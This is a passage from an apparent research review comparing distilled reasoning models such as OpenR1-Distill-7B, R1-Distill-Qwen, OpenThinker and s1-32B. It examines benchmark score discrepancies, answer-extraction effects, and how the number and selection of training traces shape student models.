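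If a finding about backtracking in mathematics does not appear in OpenR1-Distill-7B, the starting weights, the student's size and the context length are unlikely reasons. The unfinished teacher, the wider range of questions and the general-purpose examples remain possible reasons. For a finding about refusals, I expect most researchers would suspect the general-purpose examples first.

Researchers can test some of these possibilities one at a time, because Hugging Face published the full training recipe. Its configuration file accepts several datasets with a weight for each, and researchers can switch the starting model by changing one line. They could add 100,000 general examples to Mixture-of-Thoughts, retrain the model and repeat the measurement. If the effect then appears, adding such examples is enough to produce it.

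### Looser matches

OpenThinker-7B is a looser match for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It was trained on R1's outputs, but it started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained on about a seventh as many examples, and used different markers around its traces. It is also much weaker. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran both models ten times with the same software and measured 30.5% on AIME 2024 for OpenThinker-7B and 52.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

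A gap in ability can look like a difference in reasoning style. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer responses were more often wrong, even when the model finished them well within the token limit. A weaker student gets more problems wrong, so it will probably write more long responses, with more occurrences of "Wait". Comparing the two models only on problems that both solve would remove some of this effect.

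s1-32B is further from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Its starting model, teacher and answer filtering all differ, and it trained on about one eight-hundredth as many examples. Switching to s1.1-32B, which learned from R1, removes only one of these differences. If a finding failed to appear in s1-32B, almost anything could be responsible.

Loosely matched models are more useful when a replication succeeds. Finding the same backtracking direction in s1-32B would show that it doesn't depend on having R1 as the teacher, hundreds of thousands of traces or correct answers. Finding it in OpenR1-Distill-7B would rule out much less. It therefore makes sense to test how general an effect is on the most distant students, and to use the closest pair when investigating why an effect disappears.

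### Do the two models score the same?

Hugging Face presents OpenR1-Distill-7B as a replication of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning abilities. It tested both models with its own software, LightEval. Guha and colleagues tested them on 12 benchmarks with Evalchemy. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | OpenR1, Hugging Face | R1-Distill, Hugging Face | OpenR1, Guha and colleagues | R1-Distill, Guha and colleagues |
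|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 | 57.7 | 51.3 |
| AIME 2025 | — | — | 39.7 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 89.0 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.8 | 52.4 | 58.9 | 33.2 |
| JEEBench | — | — | 68.7 | 50.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, version 5 | 39.4 | 37.4 | — | — |
| LiveCodeBench, May 2023 to May 2024 | — | — | 37.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | — | — | 30.7 | 34.5 |
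| CodeElo | — | — | 30.1 | 19.9 |
| CodeForces | — | — | 29.3 | 21.1 |
| Average of all 12 | — | — | 47.2 | 42.9 |

In Hugging Face's tests, the open model closely matches its R1-Distill counterpart on three of four benchmarks. The 1.4-point gap on AIME 2024 is no larger than the one *Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports between two identical evaluations of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, each averaged over 64 responses per problem. On MATH500 the open model is 4.5 points behind, which is probably a real difference given 500 problems and four responses to each.

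In the tests by Guha and colleagues, the open model scores 4.3 points higher on average than its R1-Distill counterpart, but 85% of the difference between the models' totals comes from two benchmarks with science questions, GPQA Diamond and JEEBench, which draws on the entrance examination for India's institutes of technology. On the other ten benchmarks, the open model averages 43.9% and the R1-Distill model 43.1%.

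The two models' coding averages are also nearly equal, but their scores on individual benchmarks differ widely. R1-Distill is ahead on both sets of LiveCodeBench problems, by 10.8 points on the older set and 3.8 on the newer one. OpenR1-Distill-7B is ahead by 10.2 points on CodeElo and 8.2 on CodeForces, both collections of competitive programming problems. This pattern would make sense if Hugging Face included its earlier CodeForces-CoTs solutions in Mixture-of-Thoughts.

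The two models are close enough in overall ability for a fair comparison of their behavior, but they may solve different problems. Hugging Face links to detailed evaluation logs for its student, so researchers could run R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the same questions and count how often both models succeed or both fail.

*A Sober Look* (Hochlehnert et al.) lists a model called "OpenR1" with 48.3% on AIME 2024. This is probably an earlier model from the same project, because the paper first appeared in April 2025 and OpenR1-Distill-7B came out in late May. The paper's results therefore can't establish whether OpenR1-Distill-7B matches its R1-Distill counterpart.

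### The 33.2% on GPQA Diamond

Other measurements of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GPQA Diamond are between 15.9 and 21.5 points higher than the one by Guha and colleagues.

| Evaluation | Score | Responses per question | Temperature and top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 49.1 | 4 to 64 | 0.6 and 0.95 |
| Hugging Face, repository | 50.5 | 8 | 0.6 and 0.95 |
| Hugging Face, model card | 52.4 | 8 | 0.6 and 0.95 |
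| Zhu and colleagues, correct answer always A | 54.7 | 64 | 0.6 and 0.95 |
| Guha and colleagues | 33.2 | 3 | 0.7 and 1.0 |

Hugging Face tested all six R1-Distill models on this benchmark, and its scores are all within 2.4 points of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's own figure is therefore unlikely to be wrong.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because Guha and colleagues averaged three runs. Single runs can vary widely. When Zhu and colleagues ran the smaller R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on GPQA Diamond 64 times, its scores ranged from 34.3% to 48.0%, with an average of 40.3%.

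The sampling settings differ only slightly. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of tokens is, and top-p controls how many unlikely tokens the software excludes. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that varying the temperature from 0 to 1 could move scores on small mathematics tests by up to 15 points, but the difference here is only 0.1. The same settings gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B a normal score on AIME 2024. The token limit was 32,768 in both Hugging Face's evaluation and the one by Guha and colleagues, so that isn't the cause either.

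The order of the answer options matters more. Zhu and colleagues moved the correct answer to different positions and relabeled the options, and scores usually changed by more than 5 points. The models scored highest when the correct answer always came first under the letter A, which is how some public evaluation software arranges the questions. This may be why theirs is the highest score in the table, but an effect of that size can't explain a score as low as 33.2%.

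That leaves the prompt and the script that finds the chosen letter in the response. Other results from Guha and colleagues support this. They tested Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B with and without its system prompt, an instruction placed before the question. Removing the prompt raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 61.3% to 70.0% but lowered its score on GPQA Diamond from 55.9% to 23.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that can solve most AIME problems is unlikely to know so little science, so it probably gave its answers in a form that the script couldn't read.

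They also found that changing only the answer extractor, from Evalchemy's default to Hugging Face's, raised one of their students' MATH500 scores from 55.0% to 82.2%. Answer extraction may also have lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's MATH500 score, which was 88.0% in their evaluation but between 92.8% and 94.5% in those by DeepSeek, Hugging Face, and Hochlehnert and colleagues. The laboratories' scores agree much more closely on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

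I think answer extraction, possibly combined with an unsuitable prompt, is the most likely cause, but nobody has shown this directly. Evalchemy stores full responses to GPQA Diamond questions, so someone could settle this by reading the ones it marked wrong and counting how many contain the correct choice.

The figure affects one of the paper's main claims. Guha and colleagues kept it in the version that ICLR published in 2026, where the abstract reports a 20.5-point lead for OpenThinker3-7B over R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GPQA Diamond. Against Hugging Face's 52.4%, the lead would be 1.3 points, although scores from different software aren't strictly comparable. The broader claim is affected much less. Replacing 33.2% with 50.5% reduces OpenThinker3-7B's average lead over R1-Distill from 12.4 points to 11.0, and OpenR1-Distill-7B's from 4.3 to 2.9.

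### Claims about the 32B models

A third-party copy of the OpenThoughts3-1.2M dataset card adds another error. All ten scores in its row for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, including the 33.2%, are the ones Guha and colleagues give for the 7B model. The 32B model scores 72.6% on AIME 2024 according to DeepSeek and 69.7% according to Hugging Face, not the 51.3% in that row. Anyone who relied on this copy would conclude that a 7B open student had far outscored an R1-Distill model more than four times its size.

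Guha and colleagues describe OpenThinker2-32B as the first model trained on public reasoning data to match R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on standard benchmarks such as AIME and LiveCodeBench, and they report a 6-point lead on AIME 2025. The claim of a match is plausible, but the lead is weak evidence that the open model is better, because six points is fewer than two problems. Zhu and colleagues also obtained both 56.6% and 53.9% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on the same exam, from two sets of at least 64 runs each, so repeating the evaluation can account for almost half of such a lead.

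Other choices can add to the uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues found that scores differed by up to 3.9 points between versions of the AIME questions that handle diagrams differently. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's AIME 2024 score vary by up to 6 points between computing clusters. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran other reasoning models 30 times each, and some of their scores overlap so much that comparing one run of each model can reverse the ranking.

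A model can also match its R1-Distill counterpart on AIME but trail it on other benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested OpenThinker2-7B, the smaller model from the same release, it scored 53.0% on AIME 2024, close to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's 52.3%. On OlympiadBench, a larger set of competition problems, it scored 46.9% and R1-Distill scored 67.3%. It also scored lower than the older OpenThinker-7B on both OlympiadBench and MATH500. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that its developers had fitted the training data too closely to the benchmarks they were tracking.

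That may be right, but the MATH500 result is doubtful evidence for it. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 88.3% for OpenThinker-7B and 81.6% for OpenThinker2-7B. The order is reversed in the copied OpenThoughts card, which lists 82.8% for OpenThinker-7B and 87.6% for OpenThinker2-7B. Overfitting can't explain why two evaluations of the same models on the same 500 problems give opposite rankings. Someone should check whether LightEval parsed the model's answers incorrectly before treating the low scores as a weakness in the model.

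## How the number of training traces changes the model

DeepSeek trained its students on about 800,000 examples, while s1-32B was trained on 1,000. If both training sets produced much the same model, researchers could study R1-Distill's behavior in a student whose whole training set is small enough to read. Three groups have trained students on different amounts of data, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One found that 1,000 well-chosen traces worked about as well as 59,000, while another found that many scores were still rising at a million.

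### A thousand traces against 59,000

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on three datasets: a pool of 59,029 examples, the s1K subset they selected from it, and 1,000 examples drawn from it at random. When testing the resulting models, they cut off thinking at about 30,000 tokens and made the model answer. This cutoff is part of a decoding method they call budget forcing, which can also prolong thinking by adding "Wait".

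| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 selected (s1K) | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Full pool of 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

On AIME, the model trained on the full pool solved 16 problems, and the model trained on the selected 1,000 traces solved 15. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −13.3 to +20.0 percentage points, or from four problems fewer to six more. The experiment found no clear difference, but it could easily have missed a large one. The interval also comes from resampling the test questions, so it leaves out variation between training runs.

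The interval is narrower on MATH500, at −2.6 to +2.2 points. But scores there are already close to the maximum, so even a much better student could not have scored much higher.

The same experiment contains evidence that more data helps. Training on the full pool instead of 1,000 random examples raised scores by 16.6 points on AIME, 2.2 on MATH500 and 6.1 on GPQA Diamond. Selecting the 1,000 examples rather than drawing them at random recovered most of this gain, and training on the selected set, s1K, took 7 H100 hours, compared with 394 for the full pool.

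Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 examples could match DeepSeek's 800,000. Guha and colleagues partly answer this by listing scores for a student trained on s1K-1.1, the version of s1K with R1's traces. The student scored 95.4% on MATH500 and 63.6% on GPQA Diamond, slightly above the 94.3% and 62.1% that DeepSeek reports for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. On AIME 2024 it scored 56.7%, compared with 72.6% for R1-Distill.

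The scores come from different evaluation software, and budget forcing probably raised the 1,000-example student's scores, but I think the pattern is still informative. Training on a thousand traces is enough to match R1-Distill on the two tests where the starting model already did fairly well, but doesn't appear to be enough on the hardest one.

### From 4,000 to 64,000 traces

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues on the Sky-T1 team trained the same starting model on between 4,000 and 64,000 R1 traces. Training on 16,000 traces raised the average score from 54.2% to 69.4%. They report that more R1 data continued to help, but emphasise how much of the improvement a small dataset had already produced.

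The starting average of 54.2% matches the mean of the model's scores on four mathematics tests, MATH500, AIME 2024, OlympiadBench and AMC 2023 (an easier American competition with 40 problems). AIME and AMC make up half of the average but have only 70 problems between them. In the same paper, a student trained on the 17,000 R1 traces of Bespoke-Stratos-17k averages 73.2% on the four tests, 3.8 points above the 16,000-trace student. Because these two students were trained on almost the same number of traces, a gap of that size between neighbouring points on the curve would be weak evidence about the effect of dataset size.

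Baselines also vary. Li and colleagues measured 16.7% on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before training on traces, while Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7%. Comparisons of the two papers' gains have to account for this difference of three problems.

Li and colleagues also compared 7,000 with 17,000 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, and here the extra data made no clear difference. These are my averages over the four mathematics tests and LiveCodeBench:

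| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 QwQ traces | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| 17,000 QwQ traces | 61.1 | 64.4 |

QwQ-32B-Preview averages 63.2% on these tests, and the student averages 53.1% before training on its traces. With 7,000 traces the student had already caught up with its teacher, so another 10,000 from the same teacher could add little. If scores stop rising as traces are added, the student may therefore have matched its teacher. A student of R1 has more room to improve, since R1 scores 79.8% on AIME 2024 and the student trained on 17,000 of its traces scores 56.7%.

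### From 316 examples to 1.2 million

The OpenThoughts experiments cover the widest range of dataset sizes. Guha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 316 to 31,600 examples at successive stages of pipeline design and found a strong positive relation between dataset size and score. They then extended the comparison to all 1.2 million examples in OpenThoughts3.

Several of their experiments used the same starting model, subsets of the same dataset and the same evaluation software, so the results can go into one table.

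| OpenThoughts3 examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench, May 2023 to May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.0 | 70.8 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| 12,000 | 34.0 | 84.0 | 45.6 | 40.7 |
| 100,000 | 54.3 | 89.0 | 51.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 90.0 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

Because the sizes are so far apart, it helps to express the gains per tenfold increase in data:

$$b = \frac{A(N_2) - A(N_1)}{\log_{10}(N_2/N_1)}$$

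where $A(N)$ is the accuracy after training on $N$ examples. On AIME 2024, $b$ is 22 points between 12,000 and 100,000 examples and 14 points between 100,000 and 1.2 million. The gains are shrinking, but they are still large. On MATH500, $b$ falls from 5.4 to 0.9, and Guha and colleagues say that this test and AMC 2023 are saturating.

On LiveCodeBench, by contrast, the first 100,000 examples added 7.5 points and the next 1.1 million added 20.8. A researcher who stopped at 100,000 would have concluded that reasoning traces do little for a 7B model's programming. I don't know why most of the improvement comes so late, but only about a fifth of OpenThoughts3 is code, so the training set may have to be large before it contains enough programs.

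The early gain on GPQA Diamond probably overstates how much the student's ability improved. The starting model scored 24.6%, about what guessing would produce, so some of the 21 points gained from the first 12,000 examples may come from the student learning to write its answer in a form the scoring script can read.

Scores did not improve on every test. On 512 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard exam written by experts, the starting model scored 12.7% and the student trained on all 1.2 million examples scored 10.2%.

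The curves also have dips and jumps. Guha and colleagues found that variation between runs did not fully explain them. One candidate is the training recipe, which changes with dataset size. The number of weight updates is roughly

$$U = \frac{E N}{B}$$

where $E$ is the number of epochs and $B$ is the batch size, the number of examples the student processes before each update. With their published settings, 316 examples give about 128 updates and 1,000 examples only about 73. At 31,600 examples the student gets about 1,230 updates, but at 100,000 it gets fewer than 1,000, because the batch size rises from 128 to 512. The learning rate doubles at the same point. Guha and colleagues tuned these settings for each range of sizes, which is sensible if the aim is the best model at each size. But it means that the curve doesn't show the effect of data alone.

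### Why both claims can be true

The effect of a given number of traces depends a good deal on the size of the student model. Guha and colleagues found that Bespoke-Stratos-7B, trained on 17,000 traces, scored 14.3% on AIME 2024, no measurable improvement on its starting model's 15.0%, and that its LiveCodeBench score fell from 36.2% to 27.4%. When Li and colleagues trained a 32B model on the same traces, its AIME score rose from 16.7% to 56.7% and its LiveCodeBench score from 48.9% to 57.0%.

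However, a 7B model can learn from a dataset of that size. The same starting model reached 34.0% on AIME after training on the 12,000 OpenThoughts3 examples. Those examples came from a different teacher and used different questions, so the smaller student seems to depend more on having suitable data. None of the three groups tested a full range of dataset sizes on both a small and a large student. Training 7B and 32B models on the same nested subsets would show how much of the disagreement comes from the student.

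Selection also explains some of the disagreement, because s1K beat 1,000 randomly chosen examples by four AIME problems. But careful selection doesn't make up for a small dataset when the student model is small. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the s1 questions with R1's traces and, separately, on LIMO, another hand-curated set of about 1,000 difficult problems. LIMO states its position in its subtitle, "Less is more for reasoning". OpenThoughts3 did better than both sets across dataset sizes. The OpenThoughts3 traces came from QwQ-32B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of questions.

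A very large dataset does not guarantee a good student model. Guha and colleagues trained the 7B model on AM, a public collection of 1.4 million examples, and it scored 28.3% on AIME 2024. The same model scored higher when trained on the 12,000-example subset of OpenThoughts3, which is less than a hundredth the size of AM.

The gap between two models can depend heavily on the test. Muennighoff and colleagues illustrate s1-32B's efficiency with a plot of MATH500 scores, where it trails R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by 1.3 points. On AIME 2024, it trails by 15.9 points. Both comparisons use s1-32B's best scores, obtained with budget forcing.

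Of these explanations, I find test ceilings and student size the best supported. Because its intervals are wide, the s1 experiment can't establish that 1,000 traces are as good as 59,000, but it doesn't show that the larger set is better either. A thousand traces are enough to get a strong 32B model to reason at length and score well on moderately hard problems. There is little evidence that they are enough for 7B students, or for matching the best scores on hard problems.

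### Sixteen answers to the same question

A developer who has computing time left but no more good questions can send each question to the teacher several times. Each answer comes with a different trace, so $Q$ questions with $k$ answers each give $N = Qk$ examples.

Guha and colleagues tested one, four and 16 answers per question. They kept the total at 31,600 examples, so a student with 16 answers per question was trained on only about 2,000 different questions. They also compared keeping duplicate questions, removing only exact copies, and removing near copies as well. The table gives the average results on two science benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and JEEBench.

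| Duplicates removed | 1 answer | 4 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 45.4 | 50.9 |
| Exact copies | 47.5 | 49.6 | 49.7 |
| Near copies | 49.5 | 46.0 | 48.8 |

Sixteen answers per question gave the best score in two of the three rows. Most of the standard errors are between 0.4 and 1.2 points, and the four-answer results are erratic, so this isn't strong evidence that repetition helps. The results do suggest, surprisingly, that replacing 15 out of every 16 questions with more answers to the remaining questions barely lowers scores.

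In the OpenThoughts3 experiments on mathematics, four answers per question gave the best results and 16 came second. For code, one answer per question without deduplication scored 0.7 points lower on average than a variant with repeated sampling. That variant had 16 answers per question according to the conference version of the paper, but four according to the earlier version. The team chose 16 for all three subjects because it allowed the largest dataset. The dataset's 100,000 science examples come from only about 6,000 questions.

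Since the total was fixed, the experiment compared more answers per question with more questions. It didn't test whether a developer with only 2,000 questions gains by collecting 16 answers to each instead of one. The same paper's experiment on answer filtering for mathematics comes closer. The team trained one student on all 63,200 answers it had generated and another on a random half. If each question had 16 answers, as the pipeline implies, the random half kept about eight per question. The student trained on all the answers averaged 41.9% over eight tests and the other averaged 41.6%, each with a standard error of 0.4.

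That is a tiny gain for doubling the data, and it doesn't fit well with the steep AIME curve. The training recipe may again be partly responsible. Under the published settings, training on the larger dataset would have used batches four times as big and made half as many weight updates. The benefit of extra answers may also fade after the first few. Sampling 16 R1 answers to each of the 1,000 s1K questions would be an informative test, because the questions are already difficult and varied, and anyone can query R1.

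Repeated sampling also affects what researchers can infer from the traces. With 16 answers per question and five epochs, a student model trains on each question 80 times but on each trace only five times. If the student reuses an unusual method for a certain kind of problem, researchers should check whether it appears in one of the 16 traces or in most of them.

### Do small datasets activate existing abilities?

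Muennighoff and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why training on only 1,000 examples is so effective. A model is pretrained on trillions of tokens, including a great deal of reasoning, so it may already be able to reason, and fine-tuning would only activate that ability. They compare this with the "superficial alignment hypothesis" from an earlier paper, LIMA, which found that 1,000 examples can be enough to make a model follow users' preferences.

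It would count against the hypothesis if a student reliably solved problems that its starting model cannot solve in any number of attempts, or if its accuracy kept rising long after it had learned to write long traces. It would also count against the hypothesis if a model that had seen very little reasoning in pretraining learned just as quickly from 1,000 traces.

Li and colleagues collected evidence on repeated attempts. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem from the untrained students and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $n$ attempts is

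$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

so a model that succeeds 10% of the time will succeed at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time. On OlympiadBench, students trained on 17,000 traces did about as well in one attempt as their starting models did with the best of two to 16. That is what the activation hypothesis predicts. The starting models could already find many of the solutions, and training made them find one on the first try.

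However, this comparison uses overall scores, and the student and its starting model could reach the same total by solving different problems. A problem-by-problem comparison would be more convincing, especially a count of the problems that the student usually solves and the starting model never does. It would need many attempts per problem, since Li and colleagues note that the starting models' best-of-$n$ scores were still rising after 128 attempts.

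In a related test, Muennighoff and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer. It still scored below s1-32B. This doesn't contradict the activation hypothesis, because a majority vote discards correct answers that the model produces only occasionally.

Results from other model families partly support the hypothesis. Li and colleagues trained eight students, including Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma2-27B-it, on 17,000 traces, and seven improved noticeably on several tests. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of OlympiadBench problems even with eight attempts. Training improved its score there only marginally, as expected for a model with little ability to activate.

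With more data, a closely related Llama model did much better. When Guha and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, its score rose from 15.8% to 75.2% on AMC 2023 and from 43.2% to 83.8% on MATH500. These gains were roughly twice those of the Qwen student trained on the same examples. The two Llama experiments used different checkpoints, teachers and tests, so the comparison is imperfect. But if Llama already had the ability, it needed far more than 1,000 examples to show it.

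The long OpenThoughts curve is even harder to reconcile with a strong form of the hypothesis. The 7B student's AIME score doubled between 12,000 and 1.2 million examples, but it should have levelled off early if a small dataset activated everything and further examples taught nothing. The curve is consistent with a weaker version, in which a small dataset teaches the model to reason at length and further examples make the steps more reliable. The flat results on Humanity's Last Exam fit that version because they suggest that the traces don't supply much expert knowledge, though the scores are too low to be strong evidence.

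None of this tests the claim about pretraining directly, because Qwen's pretraining text isn't public. Researchers could use s1K to fine-tune a model whose pretraining text is public, then count the examples of reasoning in that text. Comparing two such models, one pretrained without worked solutions, would be a better test but far more expensive.

### Trace length and reflection

All of these curves measure accuracy. There appears to be no published measurement of how trace length or the frequency of reflection changes with the number of training traces. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use s1-32B in place of an R1-Distill model, since most of the findings they would want to replicate concern behaviors such as backtracking.

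Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct QwQ traces and counted the tokens and reflective keywords, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", in its responses. They took both measurements at one dataset size.

| Test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Keywords before | Keywords after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 684 | 3,972 | 0.00 | 41.75 |
| AMC 2023 | 728 | 5,037 | 0.00 | 39.20 |
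| OlympiadBench | 1,275 | 8,616 | 0.01 | 97.20 |
| AIME 2024 | 825 | 15,902 | 0.00 | 260.90 |

Fewer than 5,000 traces were therefore enough to take the model from almost no reflective keywords to dozens or hundreds per response. The student also adjusts to the problem, using about 16 keywords per 1,000 tokens on AIME and about 11 on MATH500. The effect of training on fewer or more than 4,618 examples is unknown. The model might fully acquire the habit after a few hundred traces, or the habit might keep growing along with accuracy.

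Accuracy can't stand in for the missing measurements, because Li and colleagues found that some students trained on scrambled traces wrote long responses full of these keywords without becoming more accurate. Comparing published models doesn't help much either. Even when budget forcing prolongs its thinking, s1-32B averages about 7,300 thinking tokens on AIME, less than half the length in the table. But its traces came from Gemini, so the difference could reflect the teacher's style as easily as dataset size.

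Li and colleagues report side effects at two dataset sizes. Full fine-tuning on 7,000 QwQ traces lowered Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on a multilingual test of school mathematics from 42.3% to 30.1%, while 17,000 traces lowered it to 33.0%. On a test of following instructions, the score fell from 78.7% to 70.6% with 7,000 traces and to 75.8% with 17,000. Both declines were smaller with the larger dataset.

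A similar study of reflection would take little compute. A laboratory could train students on small nested subsets of OpenThoughts3 and count reflection keywords per 1,000 tokens in their responses to the same problems. It should keep the number of weight updates similar across subset sizes and report correct and incorrect responses separately, since incorrect ones tend to be longer.

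## How question selection and answer filtering change the model

s1K beat 1,000 random questions from the same pool by four AIME problems, so a student's score depends on which questions its developer picks as well as how many. Developers can also select after the teacher has answered, by discarding responses that fail a check. The s1 team tested question selection on a 32B student, and Guha and colleagues tested both kinds of selection on 7B students. Their advice seems to conflict. The s1 team recommends a wide spread of subjects, while Guha's group found that adding more question sources lowered scores.

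### From 59,029 questions to 1,000

The s1 team collected questions from 16 sources and had Gemini write a trace for each one. Just over half came from NuminaMath, a public collection of mathematics problems taken from websites. The rest included old AIME exams, olympiad problems in several sciences and questions from standardised tests such as the LSAT. The team compiled two small sets itself, one of 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in probability and one of 23 brain-teasers of the kind trading firms ask in interviews.

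| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Collect questions from 16 sources | 59,029 |
| Drop questions on which the Gemini interface returned an error | 54,116 |
| Drop formatting faults, such as references to missing images | 51,581 |
| Drop questions that either of two Qwen models solves | 24,496 |
| Sample by subject, favouring long traces | 1,000 |

The largest cut removed easy questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct attempted the questions, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with reference solutions. The team dropped every question that either Qwen model solved. Using two models leaves fewer easy questions in the set. If each model makes one independent attempt, a question that both solve half the time has a 0.25 probability of being kept, compared with 0.5 for a single model. The larger Qwen model was also the student's starting model, so the filter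 selected questions that were hard for this particular student.

Claude then sorted the remaining questions by subject, using an American Mathematical Society classification that also covers parts of physics, biology and economics. To fill s1K, the team repeatedly picked a subject at random, with every subject equally likely, and drew one question from it. Questions with longer traces were more likely to be drawn, because the team took a long trace as a sign of a difficult problem.

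However, 384 of the 1,000 questions skipped both the difficulty test and the sampling because the team considered their source datasets good enough already. Including them directly probably undid some of the balance between subjects. Equal draws from 50 subjects would fill the remaining 616 places with about 12 questions per subject, but s1K has 109 questions in geometry, 98 in number theory and 75 in combinatorics. Most of that surplus must come from the questions included directly, unless many of the smaller subjects ran out of questions.

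### Which criterion made the difference?

The team compared s1K with three sets of 1,000 examples chosen in simpler ways. One set was random, one drew equally from all subjects regardless of difficulty, and one took the longest traces. The 95% confidence intervals are for the difference from s1K on AIME, in percentage points.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | Interval | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
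| Random | 36.7 | −27 to −3 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| Equal by subject | 26.7 | −40 to −10 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| Longest traces | 33.3 | −37 to 0 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| s1K | 50.0 | — | 93.0 | 57.6 |

s1K is clearly ahead of the random and subject-balanced sets on AIME, at least for these particular training runs. Its lead over the longest traces is five problems out of 30, and the interval just reaches zero. On GPQA Diamond the longest traces did slightly better than s1K, and the intervals for all three alternatives include zero.

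The team concluded that quality, difficulty and diversity work best together. The scores fit that conclusion, but the comparisons don't show what diversity contributes. Selecting for diversity alone produced the lowest AIME score in the table, three problems below random selection. This makes sense because a random draw from the pool is mostly mathematics, while drawing equally from each subject replaces many competition problems with biology and physics questions. The same change may have helped slightly on GPQA Diamond, a science test.

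To isolate the effect of diversity, the team would have had to train a student on questions that passed the Qwen test and were sampled for length but not balanced by subject. The set of longest traces comes closest, but it also lacks the Qwen test and the 384 direct admissions. Any of these three differences could explain its lower AIME score.

### Choosing sources for OpenThoughts3

Guha and colleagues divided the work into stages: finding question sources, mixing them, filtering the questions, removing duplicates and sampling several answers, filtering the answers, and choosing the teacher. For every option at each stage, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a separate dataset of 31,600 examples. They kept the option with the highest average over eight benchmarks (three in mathematics, three in code and two in science) and moved on to the next stage. R1 was the teacher until the last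 stage. They ran the search separately for mathematics, code and science questions.

The source of the questions strongly affected the student's scores. Among 27 sources of code questions, the best was a collection of code-golf puzzles, in which programmers compete to write the shortest program. The student trained on it averaged 38.8%, while the student trained on the worst source, a set of questions about database queries, averaged 21.6%. The starting model averages 31.2% on the same benchmarks, so training on 31,600 R1 traces for the database questions made it considerably worse. Some of the gap between sources may come from repetition, since the team reused questions when a source had fewer than 31,600.

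It didn't seem to matter whether people or models wrote the questions. The two best mathematics sources were OpenMath-2-Math, which a language model generated, and NuminaMath, which people wrote. Models trained on them scored 58.8% and 58.5%, respectively, on the mathematics benchmarks.

To mix the sources, the team ranked them by these results and combined the top one, two, four, eight or 16, keeping the total at 31,600. For code, the averages were 39.9%, 41.3%, 38.6%, 37.0% and 36.4%, respectively. The best mixtures for mathematics and science also used no more than two sources.

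These scores also give a rough idea of the noise. The best single code source scored 1.1 points higher in the mixing stage (39.9%) than in the sourcing stage (38.8%), although the two datasets should have been built in much the same way. Guha and colleagues' standard errors are mostly around 0.4 points, but they come from repeated tests of one trained model, so they leave out variation between training runs. The five-point gap between using two sources and using 16 is much larger than that 1.1-point difference, but the 1.4-point gap between one source and two could easily be chance.

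### Harder questions and longer answers

The next stage selected questions from the winning sources. For code, the best method had GPT-4o-mini rate the difficulty of each question and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, it was better to have a model answer every question directly and keep the questions with the longest answers. A stronger model improved this selection. Choosing mathematics questions by the length of GPT-4.1-mini's answers gave an average of 41.9%, compared with 39.4% with the smaller GPT-4.1-nano.

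Guha and colleagues report that the best filters beat random selection by about 4 points for mathematics and 6 for code. The mathematics gain agrees with the sourcing stage, in which unfiltered OpenMath-2-Math questions scored 38.1%. The code gain is harder to reconcile with the earlier results, because the same two code sources had already scored 41.3% with randomly drawn questions, only 1.7 points below the best filtered set. A gain of 6 points implies that another random draw scored about 37%. Difficulty filtering probably helps with code, but 6 points may overstate the gain.

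Not every filter helped. One used fastText, a small, fast text classifier, trained to distinguish questions in a good source from those in a bad one. Filtering mathematics questions this way gave an average score of 35.6%, lower than using the unfiltered source.

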